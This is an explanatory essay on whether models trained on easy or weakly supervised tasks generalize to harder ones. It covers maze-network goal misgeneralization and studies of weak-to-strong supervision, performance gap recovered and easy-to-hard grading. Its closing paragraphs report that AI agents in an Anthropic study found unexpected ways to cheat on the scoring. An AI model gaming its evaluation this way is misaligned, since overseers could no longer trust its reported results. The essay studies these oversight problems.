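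The training data contained no loops, and the researchers call the network's failure to handle them "perhaps unsurprising". The absence of loops is part of the diagnosis of goal misgeneralization rather than an objection to it, because goal misgeneralization can arise only where the training data fail to separate two goals.

The training data did not require the network to learn dead-end filling, either. It allowed several methods, and the network's design and training determined which one it learned. The same researchers trained IT-Net, a simpler implicit network, on loop-free mazes, and it solved more mazes with loops than their other networks did. In one example, it found a valid route of length 11, while the shortest had length 8.

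The word "goal" may not add anything here. The idea fits best in reinforcement learning, where agents choose actions, whereas these networks only label pixels. One could equally say the DT network learned a function that agrees with the intended one on mazes without loops. The diagnosis fits the failures on unusual starts even less well. Removing dead ends and finding the shortest path still give the same answer there, but the network often gets it wrong, so those failures look like a lack of competence.

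## What the puzzles say about supervising stronger AI systems

Companies train language models partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works only where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a future system that writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for any reviewer to check for safety. People can still judge easier tasks reliably, so it would help if models trained on those tasks also did well on tasks nobody can check.

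Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solve much larger ones, but this may be a less encouraging precedent for supervising language models than it looks, because the two kinds of experiment differ in who supplies the labels, what the model learned beforehand, and what grows at test time.

| | Maryland puzzles | Easy-to-hard supervision | Weak-to-strong supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Correct | Correct, but only for easy tasks | Partly wrong, from a weaker model |
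| Model at the start | Untrained | Pretrained on large amounts of text | Pretrained on large amounts of text |
| What grows at test time | The puzzles' size or rating, and the number of iterations | The difficulty of the questions | Nothing, but the model is stronger than its supervisor |

### Flawed labels from a weaker model

In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels comes to outperform that supervisor. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. All their models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. For each task, the researchers did the following:

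1. They *fine-tuned* a small model on correct answers, which means they trained it further on that one task. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's answers to new questions.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find its ceiling.

Their measure of success is *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

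If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. They did much worse at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where they usually recovered about 10%. This is discouraging because reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on models that make this prediction.

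The third test used chess puzzles from the Maryland group's 2021 data. The models received each position as the list of moves that led to it, instead of as twelve boards. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was slightly smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Pretraining had included games between players rated 1,800 or higher, so the students already had some chess skill. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

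PGR cannot reveal such harm because it compares the student only with its supervisor. If the larger model in the example above could have scored 72% before fine-tuning, the weak labels would have lowered its accuracy despite a PGR of 0.5.

Burns and colleagues found no method that worked on every task. They improved the language results by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Using a chain of models of intermediate size, each supervising the next, helped on chess but brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences.

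### Correct labels on easy tasks

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues also used the chess puzzles for their original purpose. They fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles only, with rating limits between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. Fine-tuning did not improve the models' performance on these harder puzzles and sometimes made it slightly worse. It often helped on puzzles somewhat above the training limit, up to a rating of about 1,500. The Maryland group's default chess test covers only the start of this range.

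Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. (This is Mohit Bansal, not the Arpit Bansal who worked on the maze networks.) They tested Llama-2-70b and other open models on school and college science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Their measure, *supervision gap recovered*, uses the untrained-on-task model as its baseline and so avoids the flaw in PGR:

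SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

All three scores are accuracies on hard questions. They come from a model given easy examples, one given hard examples, and one given none.

SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. In many of the tests, the researchers gave the model only ten solved examples in its prompt and did not change its parameters. SGR fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Easy examples could be the better choice when hard ones cost twice as much to collect, or when 20% of the hard labels were wrong compared with 10% of the easy ones. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining, which would mean that part of the apparent generalization was memorization.

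In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained graders as well as solvers. They argue that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a grader's skill should carry over to harder problems more readily than a solver's. Their main test was MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained graders to check each step of solutions to problems at levels 1–3, then used them on problems at all five levels. A grader can pick the best of many attempted solutions or supply the reward for training the solver further.

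The second use raised a small model's accuracy on 500 test problems from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems (levels 4 and 5), it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. These percentages fit a test set with 238 easy and 262 hard problems, so the model solved 23 more easy problems and three more hard ones. With a different set of training solutions, the gain was 41 easy problems and seven hard ones.

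The evidence from choosing among attempts is better. Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and chose the answer by vote. Weighting the votes by the grader's scores helped most on the hard problems. In a programming test, using graders trained on introductory exercises to choose the best of 16 attempts solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when taking the model's single most likely answer.

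All three groups cite the Maryland work, but none of them used its networks. Burns and colleagues took their chess data from that work and cite both the dataset paper and its companion. Hase and colleagues cite the companion and the 2022 follow-up as evidence that extra iterations help with problems that need more steps. Sun and colleagues cite the companion as one of four sources for the term "easy-to-hard generalization".

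### Eliciting a skill or learning one

The main objection to comparing these results with the puzzles is that a pretrained model may already be able to do the hard task. The easy examples then only have to elicit that ability by showing the model what is wanted. Hase and colleagues favour this explanation and do not claim to have taught their models new skills. Ten third-grade science questions are very unlikely to teach a model college physics. A maze network, by contrast, starts from random parameters and has to learn its whole procedure from the 9×9 mazes. Its success shows that a network can learn a method from small problems that works on larger ones. The language-model results do not show this, because a language model could do well on hard questions without having learned any such method from the easy ones.

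*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows how far elicitation can go, using a method that fine-tunes a model without any human labels. On one task where pretrained models are much better than people, the method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached about 60%. The researchers then designed a task on which it had to fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but asked the model only to judge which poems were better. The model could not discover this preference because it had no connection to the model's existing idea of a good poem. Prefix sums present the same problem, since an untrained network has no concept of parity to elicit.

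Eliciting existing abilities is harder to distinguish from teaching new ones when a model trains on whole chains of reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), training on long worked solutions to Countdown, a toy arithmetic game, made strong models better at mathematics, programming and science. The game contains no science, so the models must already have had the scientific knowledge. But they may have learned other skills from it, such as when to check a result or try another approach. Weaker models seem mostly to have copied the length and style of the solutions.

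The puzzles have the opposite limitation, because their labels are correct and so can't be used to study what happens when a supervisor makes mistakes. The effect depends heavily on the kind of mistake. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same share of errors but different patterns. The student could average out random errors and do much better than its labels, but it copied errors that followed a pattern it could easily learn. In an extreme version, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to every question, and PGR for ordinary fine-tuning fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

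Human mistakes may be closer to the second kind. Language models learn from human writing and may become very good at predicting what a person would say, including that person's mistakes. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason their own results could be too optimistic. Another is that their models were pretrained on plenty of human-level work, while no such record of superhuman work exists.

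Correct labels are not enough either, because a network can learn the wrong task from them, as the maze network did. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) raises a similar concern about language models. It tests easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods on data where some feature other than the truth stands out, because standard benchmarks may not contain such features. A model could learn to rely on that feature from the easy examples and keep using it on hard questions, where nobody would notice.

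### Hard for people and hard for models

Schwarzschild and Goldstein were part of the team that made *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which gives every problem a numerical difficulty. Three of its six datasets were new: mathematics competitions, programming contests and Lichess puzzles. The others contain existing questions on arithmetic, science and common sense. For chess and programming, the team used Glicko-2, the rating system that Lichess uses. For the rest, it used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together:

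P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and c is the chance of guessing right. If ability equals difficulty on a question with four options, the probability of a correct answer is 0.25 + 0.75/2, or about 63%. The test-takers were students for the competitions and thousands of language models for the three older datasets.

The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo separately on different ranges of difficulty. On mathematics, the gains were generally largest on test problems about as hard as the training problems. For small models pretrained on chess games, the gains extended across a wider range of puzzle difficulty.

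Kordi, Nayak and colleagues studied this on a larger scale in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025). They divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, again estimated from the results of thousands of models, and fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one level at a time. Training on one level helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones. When the levels were far apart, models sometimes did worse than without fine-tuning.

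This finding and that of Hase and colleagues can both be true because the studies asked different questions. Hase and colleagues compared easy training data with hard training data, and the two can be almost equally useful even if neither helps much. Kordi and colleagues also used models already trained to follow instructions, which may have left less for further training to elicit.

Their definitions of difficulty differed too. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures, such as school grade and question length, were only weakly related to difficulty for models. In grade-school arithmetic, problems with more reasoning steps were harder for models (a correlation of 0.49), but the MATH dataset showed almost no relation (−0.08). Human difficulty is still the right measure for the supervision problem, because it determines which tasks people can label. But a question that is hard for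 people and easy for a model does not test whether the model can extrapolate.

### Running longer

Language models usually get more computation for a hard question by writing out more reasoning. Geiping and colleagues, including Goldstein, instead used the Maryland approach in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). They trained a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that runs a block of layers repeatedly before producing each word or part of a word. The model has recall and a random starting state, and they varied the number of iterations during training. More iterations improved the model's answers, especially on reasoning tasks, but most of the gain came within the first 32, the average number used in training. The maze networks, by contrast, kept improving far beyond their training depth.

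Two small puzzle solvers also reuse their layers. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 27 million parameters and two recurrent parts, one of which updates more slowly. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from the same year, replaces both parts with a single two-layer network of about 7 million parameters. TRM solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with HRM's 55%, and 85% of the Maze-Hard mazes, compared with HRM's 75%. Both models trained on about 1,000 examples per puzzle type, without pretraining on text, so they had to learn their methods from the examples, like the Maryland networks. But their Sudoku and maze tests used puzzles of the same size and kind as their training puzzles, so the scores are not evidence of easy-to-hard generalization.

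### Supervision experiments in 2026

Recent work suggests that the training method matters as much as the difficulty of the data. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained language models on small graph problems, with at most 14 nodes and edges in total, and tested them on larger ones. Every method helped except plain fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning generally worked best. But when the same kind of procedure appeared in a different form, the training barely helped or did harm, because what the models had learned was tied to the way the problems looked.

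Training on easy problems alone is rarely the best choice when harder ones are available. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examines a method in which a student model writes its own solutions and learns from a teacher model's feedback. Students that trained only on grade-school arithmetic, or only on extremely hard mathematics, generally did worse than those that trained on a broad mixture. This suggests that a lack of labels for hard problems makes training less effective, though it doesn't settle how to supervise a model without them.

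In Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents researched how to train a strong model with a weaker supervisor. The student had 4 billion parameters and the supervisor had half a billion. Two human researchers spent seven days on the best existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production.

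The agents could send their results to a server for scoring. Calculating PGR requires the correct answers, so the agents were improving their methods using information that a human supervisor of a superhuman system would not have. Anthropic also reports that the agents found unexpected ways to cheat on the scoring, and it now considers the main bottleneck to be designing good tests rather than coming up with new ideas.
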